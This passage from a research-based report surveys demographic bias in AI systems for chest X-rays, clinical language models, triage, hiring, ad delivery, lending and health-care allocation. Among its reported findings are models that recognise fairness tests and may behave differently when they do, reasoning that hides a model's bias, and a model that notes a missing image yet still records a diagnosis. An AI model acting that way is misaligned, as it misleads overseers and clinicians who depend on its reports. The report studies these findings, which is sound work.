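The AUC is the same for both groups, but the model misses almost twice as many ill patients in group B. Lowering that group's threshold to 0.5 would make both error rates equal across the groups. The narrow classifiers showed the same pattern of more missed illness and fewer false alarms.

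### Foundation models on the same X-rays

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared a proprietary foundation model with a narrow network on 127,118 CheXpert images. The foundation model's developers had pretrained it on ordinary pictures and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Glocker and colleagues trained small classifiers on its output, using the same images that were used to train the narrow network. They then drew test sets in which the groups had similar ages and disease rates, which answers one objection to the 2021 study.

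The researchers scored each model by subtracting its false positive rate from its true positive rate. A model that detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people would score 0.6. The classifiers built on the foundation model scored lower overall than the narrow network, and their scores varied more between groups. For "no finding", their score for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below the average across groups. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, their score for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average. The researchers concluded that the foundation model might be unsafe for clinical use.

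However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of broader pretraining. The foundation model's weights were not public, so Glocker and colleagues could not change them, whereas the narrow network's weights had been trained on CheXpert. Inherited bias is harder to remove when a model's weights are frozen, which could account for some of the difference.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned by matching X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports. A user can ask it about a disease in words without first training it on labelled examples, which could in theory reduce the bias that comes from human labels. The study used five X-ray collections: MIMIC from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, NIH from Bethesda in Maryland, PadChest from Alicante in Spain and VinDr from Hanoi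 in Vietnam.

On MIMIC, CheXzero misclassified women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients, much like the narrow classifiers. CheXzero learned from radiologists' reports instead of disease labels, but this may have made little difference because the narrow classifiers' labels also came from such reports.

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. It detected an enlarged central chest, pleural effusion and lung opacity about as accurately as they did, or better, but the share of cases it missed varied more between groups than theirs did. The sample was small for comparing groups. If its racial mix matched that of the whole collection, only about 36 of the images came from Black patients, and fewer came from Black patients with any one disease.

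PadChest allowed a broader test, covering 48 findings that each had more than 100 images and that the model detected reasonably accurately. The share of cases the model missed differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 findings.

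Chance probably produced some of the gaps between men and women. If a finding had 100 images, half from women, and a model's true miss rate were 30% for both sexes, the measured gap would still exceed five points more than half the time. The age gaps are too large and too common for chance to be the main explanation, though the largest, 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, came from only 163 images.

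*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero and five similar models on MIMIC-CXR and found clear performance gaps by age but smaller ones by sex and race. This need not contradict the CheXzero results above, because Sourget and colleagues measured how well the models ranked images, while Yang and colleagues counted errors at a fixed threshold.

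Five of the six broader models were also better at detecting a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed a chest drain, a common treatment for it. Earlier researchers had found the same shortcut in narrow models. A model that relies on the drain is least useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

A model with no medical specialisation can have smaller gaps between groups and still be a poor choice. In the CheXpert tests in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), the general image model DINOv2 had no significant gaps by sex or age, but it had the lowest median score of the models compared.

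### One test for narrow, medical and general models

Lotfinia and colleagues made the closest comparison by changing only the encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. They applied nine public encoders to chest X-rays: one narrow network trained to recognise chest diseases, two broader medical models and six general image models. For each encoder and each of 13 findings, they trained the same kind of simple classifier and set one threshold for all patients, for a total of 117 models.

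Two of the hospitals, in Boston and Stanford, had recorded race. Within each of them, none of the 117 models ranked images significantly better for one racial group than for another. But the gap in false positive rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was significant for 107 models at the Boston hospital, with a median of 12 percentage points, and for 54 at the Stanford hospital, with a median of six.

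Fewer false alarms tended to go with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' disease-free images and 28% of white patients'. It detected 50% of the cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. Racial differences in missed cases were not statistically significant within either hospital as a whole, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for differences in false alarms.

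The researchers then pretrained 22 more encoders with different methods and data, and added an untrained one with random weights. The table shows the median gap in false positive rates between racial groups within hospitals.

| Encoders | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Nine public encoders | 9.2 points |
| Pretrained on chest X-rays with the hospital's own racial mix | 8.9 points |
| Pretrained on a racially balanced set | 9.6 points |
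| Pretrained with reports that omit race, sex and age | 9.2 points |
| Pretrained with reports that state race, sex and age band | 10.2 points |
| Random weights | 9.3 points |

For the public encoders, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3.5 points. The observed gap hardly changed with the pretraining data, so it probably comes from what all these models shared: the patients, the labels used to train the final classifier, and the single threshold. This is consistent with the occupation experiments on RoBERTa, where the fine-tuning data alone were enough to cause the bias.

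The result may not hold for models that developers retrain throughout, because all the encoders were frozen. The test could also have missed smaller differences in ranking. In Boston the median gap in AUC was 6.0 points, but a gap would typically have had to reach 8.2 points to be detected. For age, unlike race, gaps in ranking within hospitals were significant in 64 of the 117 models.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, but did not test this remedy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had objected to separate thresholds. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial groups and three kinds of insurance make 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a reliable threshold. Racial categories also have unclear boundaries, and equalizing both error rates can require deliberately making predictions worse for some patients. Lotter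 avoided some of these problems by setting thresholds based on the direction from which the X-ray was taken. This reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis without using race.

### Reading race, age and sex from an X-ray

An X-ray can act as a proxy for a patient's race, age or sex. Yang and colleagues froze CheXzero and trained a simple classifier on its internal features to predict these characteristics, using 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each group. The AUC was 92 for identifying women, 94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 78 for Black patients. Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race.

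Foundation models may retain more information about patients' sex and race than narrow ones. Glocker and colleagues compared a foundation model with a narrow one, testing whether the main patterns in each model's features differed between sexes and racial groups. They found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the narrow model.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this information might cause the unequal errors. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against a simple link. The researchers adapted the frozen foundation model Rad-DINO to eight labels in three ways: with a simple classifier, a small neural network, and attention pooling, which combines information from several of the model's layers.

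Attention pooling was the most accurate method for every label. For pneumonia, its AUC was 86, compared with 79 for the simple classifier. It also predicted race best, with an AUC of about 94 or 95 for each racial group, compared with 77 to 83 for the small neural network. But it widened the gaps in diagnostic performance for some diseases and narrowed them for others. When Gupta and colleagues pooled only the model's early layers, race was harder to predict than with any other combination of layers, yet some of the diagnostic gaps were among the largest.

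A hospital therefore has to measure a model's results for each group and each disease, because it cannot judge fairness from the model's overall accuracy or from how well its features reveal race. Gupta and colleagues measured only ranking, so their results don't show whether the adaptation method affects errors at a shared threshold.

### Language models and altered cases

Bias can also enter a language model's answers through the written case, which usually states the patient's age and sex and sometimes race. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 variations each and collected 1.7 million answers, according to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026). Other researchers cite this study, among others, for the finding that medical recommendations vary with race, sex and social circumstances.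 With so many answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance.

Studies of other models and in other countries have found similar results. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that in simulated clinical tasks, the Chinese model Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and judged that women needed less pain medication. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that bias by gender and by race or ethnicity was particularly common.

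Results for newer models in radiology are less clear. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. They wrote eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The models received either the images or a written description of them, with three different prompts, and gave 123,552 answers in all.

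The researchers concluded that the models were biased and that step-by-step reasoning might help. Ten comparisons between groups were significant with a basic prompt, four with a prompt that asked the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times, and none with a prompt to think step by step.

Their figures are weak evidence for either conclusion. They made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and 14 were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce if race and sex made no difference. Many comparisons also reused the same answers, so chance differences would tend to appear in clusters. GPT-5's accuracy with written descriptions was between 80.5% and 82.3% for every group and prompt. It fell to about 50% with the images themselves, a far larger difference than any between groups.

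This kind of test also cannot replace the X-ray studies. Horiuchi and colleagues changed the words "Black" or "White" in the case but not the images. A model could pass the test and still miss more disease in real images from Black patients.

### Emergency triage

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional ones at triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The language models' advantage in accuracy depended on the dataset. On Korean hospital records, GPT-4o chose the correct urgency level out of five for 72% of patients when its prompt included similar past cases, compared with 48% for the best conventional model. On records from MIMIC, both were correct about 68% of the time.

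The researchers tested only the language models for bias, so the study does not show which kind of model is less biased. They started from 205 real cases and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they removed cases with too little information, 2,280 versions remained. On a scale where 1 is the most urgent, GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average score of 2.38 and otherwise identical white men 3.05.

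Such results run against the usual disparities in health care. White men had the lowest or joint-lowest priority in three of the seven models. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training intended to make models safer may have created the preference, but they could not test this. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, showed no significant differences. Prompting other models to reason step by step reduced the bias, though race still made a significant difference in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

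A conventional model that uses only vital signs and symptoms would pass this test automatically, because changing the patient's race would not change its input. It could still make more errors for one group if, for example, it learned from the decisions of triage nurses who underestimated that group's pain. Lee and colleagues describe their work as an early, pre-clinical evaluation.

### Examples in the prompt and missing images

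The examples a hospital puts in a prompt can also introduce bias. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets of labelled medical images before asking about new ones. When cancer was more common in the examples from one skin-tone group, the models predicted it more often for new patients in that group, with differences of up to 30 percentage points. On chest X-rays, changing how often men and women in the examples had a collapsed lung shifted predictions by up to about 10 points. The models were worse at identifying sex from an X-ray than skin tone from a photograph, which may explain the smaller effect.

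Balancing the examples did not always help. GPT-4o's predictions differed little between skin tones when the prompt contained no examples. When it contained examples in which cancer was equally common in both groups, the model predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often for darker skin. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to test the prompt along with the model.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the later models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. Vohra told the models that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, but attached no image. This could happen in a hospital if software failed to pass on a scan. Across 11,700 requests, Vohra varied the patient's stated age, sex and race.

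Claude declined to diagnose a "skin mole" when the prompt gave no details about the patient. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it answered "melanoma" 94 times out of 100. When asked about a chest X-ray from a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 77 times out of 100. It did so equally often for a Black woman of the same age. For a 32-year-old white man, it most often diagnosed a collapsed lung. Gemini almost never gave a diagnosis.

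In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude wrote in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would have recorded a melanoma diagnosis made without an image.

These answers may partly reflect real disease rates, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra did not try to separate accurate knowledge of disease rates from stereotypes in the training data. Either way, diagnosing without an image is an error. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 requests, while GPT-5.4 answered much as before.

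### A model with smaller gaps than radiologists

The best evidence for broader models comes from BiasCareVL, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*. They trained it on 3.44 million samples from more than 15 kinds of medical imaging and designed it to limit the influence of the most common patterns in the data. They compared how accurately the model and three radiologists sorted chest X-rays into 26 categories. The table shows the largest difference in accuracy between groups, in percentage points.

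| | Racial groups | Age groups |
|---|---|---|
| BiasCareVL | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Radiologists working alone | 2.7 to 2.9 | 11.8 to 14.4 |
| Radiologists using BiasCareVL | – | 8.5 to 10.8 |

BiasCareVL was also 8.1 points more accurate than the radiologists overall and outperformed them in every age group. This suggests that a broad model need not be less fair than the doctors it assists, even though the CheXzero results might imply otherwise.

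However, Yang and colleagues counted missed cases, while Li and colleagues measured accuracy, which combines missed cases with false alarms. If 5% of X-rays show a disease, a model that never detects it is 95% accurate, so small gaps in accuracy can hide large gaps in missed disease. Some categories had as few as six examples. BiasCareVL also had the advantage of being fine-tuned on data from the same benchmark. Its developers compared its results by race and age with radiologists' results, not a narrow model's.

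The test in which three radiologists used BiasCareVL came closer to clinical practice than anything else in these studies. With BiasCareVL's help, all three became more accurate and their results differed less between age groups. However, they were labelling stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

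## What harm has followed in hiring and lending?

Unlike the medical tests, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers decisions about real people. It analyses 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Models built by one company, pymetrics, scored all the applications. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

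### How pymetrics trained its models

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The models used only data on how applicants played, not their names or CVs.

For each employer, pymetrics trained a narrow model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random profiles in its database. Applicants whose gameplay was more like the employees' got higher scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers made the final decisions, but a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so the researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

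The label in this design is "plays like a current employee", a stand-in for "would do the job well". Past hiring could affect the model through this label. Suppose group B makes up 5% of an employer's staff and 30% of the database, and that 60% of people in group B play cautiously, compared with 40% in group A. Suppose also that caution has nothing to do with the job. Cautious play would still appear in about 41% of the positive examples and 46% of the negative ones, so the model could learn to score cautious players lower.

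pymetrics tried to prevent this by adjusting each model to reduce differences between groups. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them in this way during training.

### How averaging hid the disparities

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, above the 0.8 warning level. The researchers also averaged across positions in a different way and got 0.839, also above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

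But the US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and opposite disparities in different jobs can cancel out in an overall figure. Here is an invented example with two jobs.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

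The overall ratio is well above 0.8, but that doesn't help the people in group B who wanted job 1. Bommasani and colleagues give the extreme example of a company that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose overall selection rates for men and women could still be equal.

The ratio of two groups' recommendation rates across all jobs can look fine even when the same group is recommended less often in every job. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B, and the model for another job recommends 40% and 30%. Group B's rate is 0.75 times group A's in both jobs. If group A's applications are split evenly between the jobs, 60% are recommended overall. If group B sends 90% of its applications to the first job, 57% are recommended overall, and the ratio rises to 0.95.

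When the researchers tested each position separately, they counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6%.

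Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all the applications Black applicants made. If the models had recommended these applications at the same rate as those from the most favoured group, they would have recommended 11,513 more. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, with a shortfall of 29,320 recommendations. Fewer than 1% of positions showed it for Hispanic or white applicants. After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions.

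The true numbers may be higher, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The researchers recommend that auditors test each position separately, which New York City's guidance for hiring audits does not appear to require.

The study measures outcomes but does not isolate training data as their cause. The researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and they had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. The disparities could come from the choice of employees as positive examples, the games, the threshold of 0.5 or differences in who applied for which job. Retraining the same models on data from different employees would help separate these explanations. The findings also do not prove that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can justify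 an investigation, but an employer may be able to show that its selection method serves a genuine business need.

### Rejected everywhere

An *algorithmic monoculture* arises when many employers use the same or similar algorithms. Critics fear that it will shut the same people out of every job. The researchers used the pymetrics data to run the first large test of that fear in real hiring, because they could follow one person's applications to different companies.

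Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, got no recommendation from any of them. The pattern is clearer in the larger group of 35,712 people who applied to four positions, of whom 10% got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, only 3% of people would be rejected all four times, and about one in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. The researchers did this calculation more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and found that for every number of applications, more people were rejected from all their positions than chance would produce.

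One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. If two models favored similar traits, someone who did badly with one would probably do badly with the other. Companies also shared 42 of the models, although few applicants encountered the same shared model twice.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to the number expected by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess in their own data may come from employers sharing a vendor. But the economists had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them independently.

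Applying more widely would have reduced applicants' risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited the simulation to models connected to each person's actual applications through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

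### Is monoculture itself the problem?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each. If both firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, different people may be hired, but two still get jobs and one does not. With random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out under either system.

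Critics also worry that one biased algorithm could put everyone from a group at the bottom, whereas 90 different algorithms seem unlikely to all do so. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can miss out without coming last. For example, someone ranked second by every firm will get no job if each firm has a different favourite and hires only one person. Whether a shared algorithm is worse for a group therefore depends on the biases of the algorithms available. If every available algorithm puts some group last, sharing one is sure to exclude a whole group, while using a mixture might not. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by bad luck.

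Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about information more convincing. Different algorithms make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one firm underrates may find a job at another. If every firm uses the same algorithm, nobody corrects its mistakes. Averaging the scores of many algorithms could preserve the benefit of having different ones, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one shared algorithm than in many.

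The disagreement is partly about whether reaching a human recruiter matters if you do not get the job. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, thinks that people whom algorithms always screen out could reasonably object if an easy alternative, such as some randomness in screening, would spread the rejections more widely. Hedden and Raghavan think that being considered is usually worth little if it does not lead to a job. The pymetrics data cannot settle this, because the researchers do not know whom the employers hired. The argument about the number of jobs does not affect the finding of adverse impact, because that finding is about which groups the models recommended.

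### Name-swap tests of general-purpose models

Employers can also use a general-purpose model to read CVs. Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model CVs that are identical except for the name, much as economists have long done with human recruiters.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tests three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. All three derive from the general-purpose model Mistral 7B. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 CVs and selected the CVs whose numbers were most similar to those for a job description. They then checked whether the selected CVs came equally from each gender and racial group.

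White names did significantly better in 85.1% of these tests. According to HR Dive, Black names did better in 9%, male names in 52% and female names in 11%. Black men's names did not do better than white men's in any test. These percentages count tests in which one group had a statistically significant advantage, however small, so they do not mean that a white applicant had an 85% chance of beating an otherwise identical Black applicant.

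The result also depended on how the researchers chose the names. A name that is rare in the training text may have a less reliable representation, so they tried to control for how often each name appeared in a large collection of web text and other sources. In one version, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, roughly matching the US population. Changing the matching method could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore come from how common a name is, although a real applicant with a rare name would be disadvantaged by that too. Shortening the CVs also increased the number of biased results by 22.2%, presumably because the name then made up more of the text.

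Chatbot-style models have changed a lot since then. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 of them whether to invite applicants to a telephone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants per model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs amounts to 2.1 percentage points in favour of white applicants, similar to the gaps economists have found among human recruiters. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points.

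None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first reversed a bias learned in pretraining and later came closer to removing it. They did not test this explanation, and they had only one model from 2023.

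Other researchers have also found that models favor women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the models tested, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes two earlier studies with similar results. In one, Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models favored women across 70 professions. In the other, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

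### Why the tests disagree

A model that looks fair in a simple test can show bias in a realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructing models not to discriminate worked well when the prompt contained little else. When the prompt included details that a real employer might add, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing names did not fully solve the problem, because a model could infer race from a college that mostly Black students attend. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations that did not reveal the bias.

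Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal states. They compared a model's average internal activity for texts about Black and white people, and treated the difference as a direction that represents race. They then moved the model's activity to the midpoint along that direction whenever it processed an application, and did the same for gender. The gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals.

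Bias also depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Each CV had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men. An employer could therefore find that a model selects women for interview slightly more often but still suggests paying them less.

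But part of the pay gap came from wording. The men's versions used words such as "technical" or "decisive", and the women's used words such as "understanding" or "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still raised pay estimates for men in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

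*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most careful recent test, found almost no difference between groups. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

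Models may show less bias when they recognise a test. The models always ranked four applications equally when only the names differed, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and again found no significant bias. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or sex. The study used only names as clues to race and sex, and only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so it does not rule out bias triggered by dialect or other details in a CV.

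The direction of bias in these tests depended on the model, the task and the prompt, and none of the tests followed real applicants. They therefore do not support a general claim that language models discriminate against women and minorities in hiring, but they do suggest that an employer should test the exact set-up it plans to use. Having a person make the final choice may not be enough protection. In an experiment described by the University of Washington, 528 people showed little racial bias when they chose candidates alone, but copied the bias of simulated AI recommendations when given them.

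### Who sees a job advert

Bias can also affect people before they apply. Facebook's software chooses which users see an advert partly by predicting who will respond to it. If men have clicked on more job adverts for mechanics in the past, the software may show new ones mainly to men, even if the employer did not ask for this. This would be a case of historical bias.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts. France's equality watchdog, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion later that year and called the practice indirect discrimination. Both cases drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which had placed job adverts without targeting either sex. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women. Meta said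 it disagreed with the French decision and was assessing its options.

Both bodies found discrimination, though their decisions are not legally binding. The tests are good evidence that ads were delivered unequally, but they cannot show how much of the inequality came from past clicks and how much from other parts of the system, such as the auction in which advertisers compete to reach each user.

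### The case against Workday

In the United States, the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software that, by its own account, more than 11,500 organisations use. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). No court has yet decided whether any discrimination took place.

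In May 2025 a judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination against Workday. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law go ahead, Law360 reports in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. By September the plaintiffs were seeking a class action on behalf of Black applicants and others, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

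On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the class action and to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says employers made the decisions, and there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

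Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same experience, rejection or silence, with 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. A comparison of rejection rates would be stronger evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection are likely to report rejections from both kinds of employer, whatever effect the software had.

The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. The plaintiffs' difficulty shows how unusual the pymetrics data are. Bommasani and colleagues had a score for every application and the race of about 40% of applicants, so they could calculate impact ratios for individual jobs. Without such records, a real disparity would be hard to prove and even harder to trace to training data.

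### Credit decisions

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its lending practices put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Only some of the allegations concerned training data. The attorney general said that Earnest had trained models on discretionary human decisions, which may have introduced label bias. Earnest had also allegedly used the average default rate at an applicant's college as a feature. This rate could act as a proxy for race, and using it means judging applicants partly by how others at their college repaid their loans. Earnest also allegedly had a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Better training data would not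 have changed that rule, because it was not learned by a model.

A different problem affects people with *thin credit files*, meaning few past loans or payments on record. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a 96% chance of repaying and the other half have an 80% chance, and a lender approves anyone above 90%. Group A has detailed files, so the lender can tell the two kinds of borrower apart and approves half the group. Group B's files are too thin for that, so everyone in it gets the average score of 88% and the lender refuses them all, including the half who would have qualified with detailed files. The scores are still correct on average, and the labels may be correct too.

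In a 2021 study of US credit scores and mortgages, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain less useful information rather than because the scoring model fits them badly. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approvals between these groups and other borrowers by about half. The estimate comes from an economic model, not a trial, but it suggests that lenders would gain more from new information, such as records of rent payments, than from retraining on the same files.

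More powerful models do not necessarily make lending fairer. A 2022 study by Fuster and others, cited by Gao and colleagues, found that machine learning can predict credit risk more accurately while widening racial disparities, because some groups gain more from the better predictions than others.

Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test found no significant difference by name when general-purpose models judged consumer credit files. Its rankings were less precise than those for hiring, so it could have missed a small penalty. The test also used the same files for every group, so it could detect a model that reacts to a name but not one that refuses good borrowers because they have little credit history.

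## What harm has followed in health care allocation, welfare and policing?

Researchers in health care, unlike those in the pymetrics study of hiring, can check a model's scores against medical records, which provide an independent measure of how ill patients are. One team used these records to trace a large racial disparity to the choice of label, the outcome the model was trained to predict.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

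US health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that selected patients for such a programme. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

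The algorithm was trained on past insurance records to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Race was not one of its inputs. The cost figures were accurate, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

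Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected. *Dissecting racial bias* estimates that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at that point. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly describe it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias* also compared new models trained on different labels. Black patients made up about 14% of the top group when the label was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The better label therefore made a large difference, but a smaller one than the 46.5% estimate suggests.

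The study shows who missed out on extra help, but not how much their health suffered as a result.

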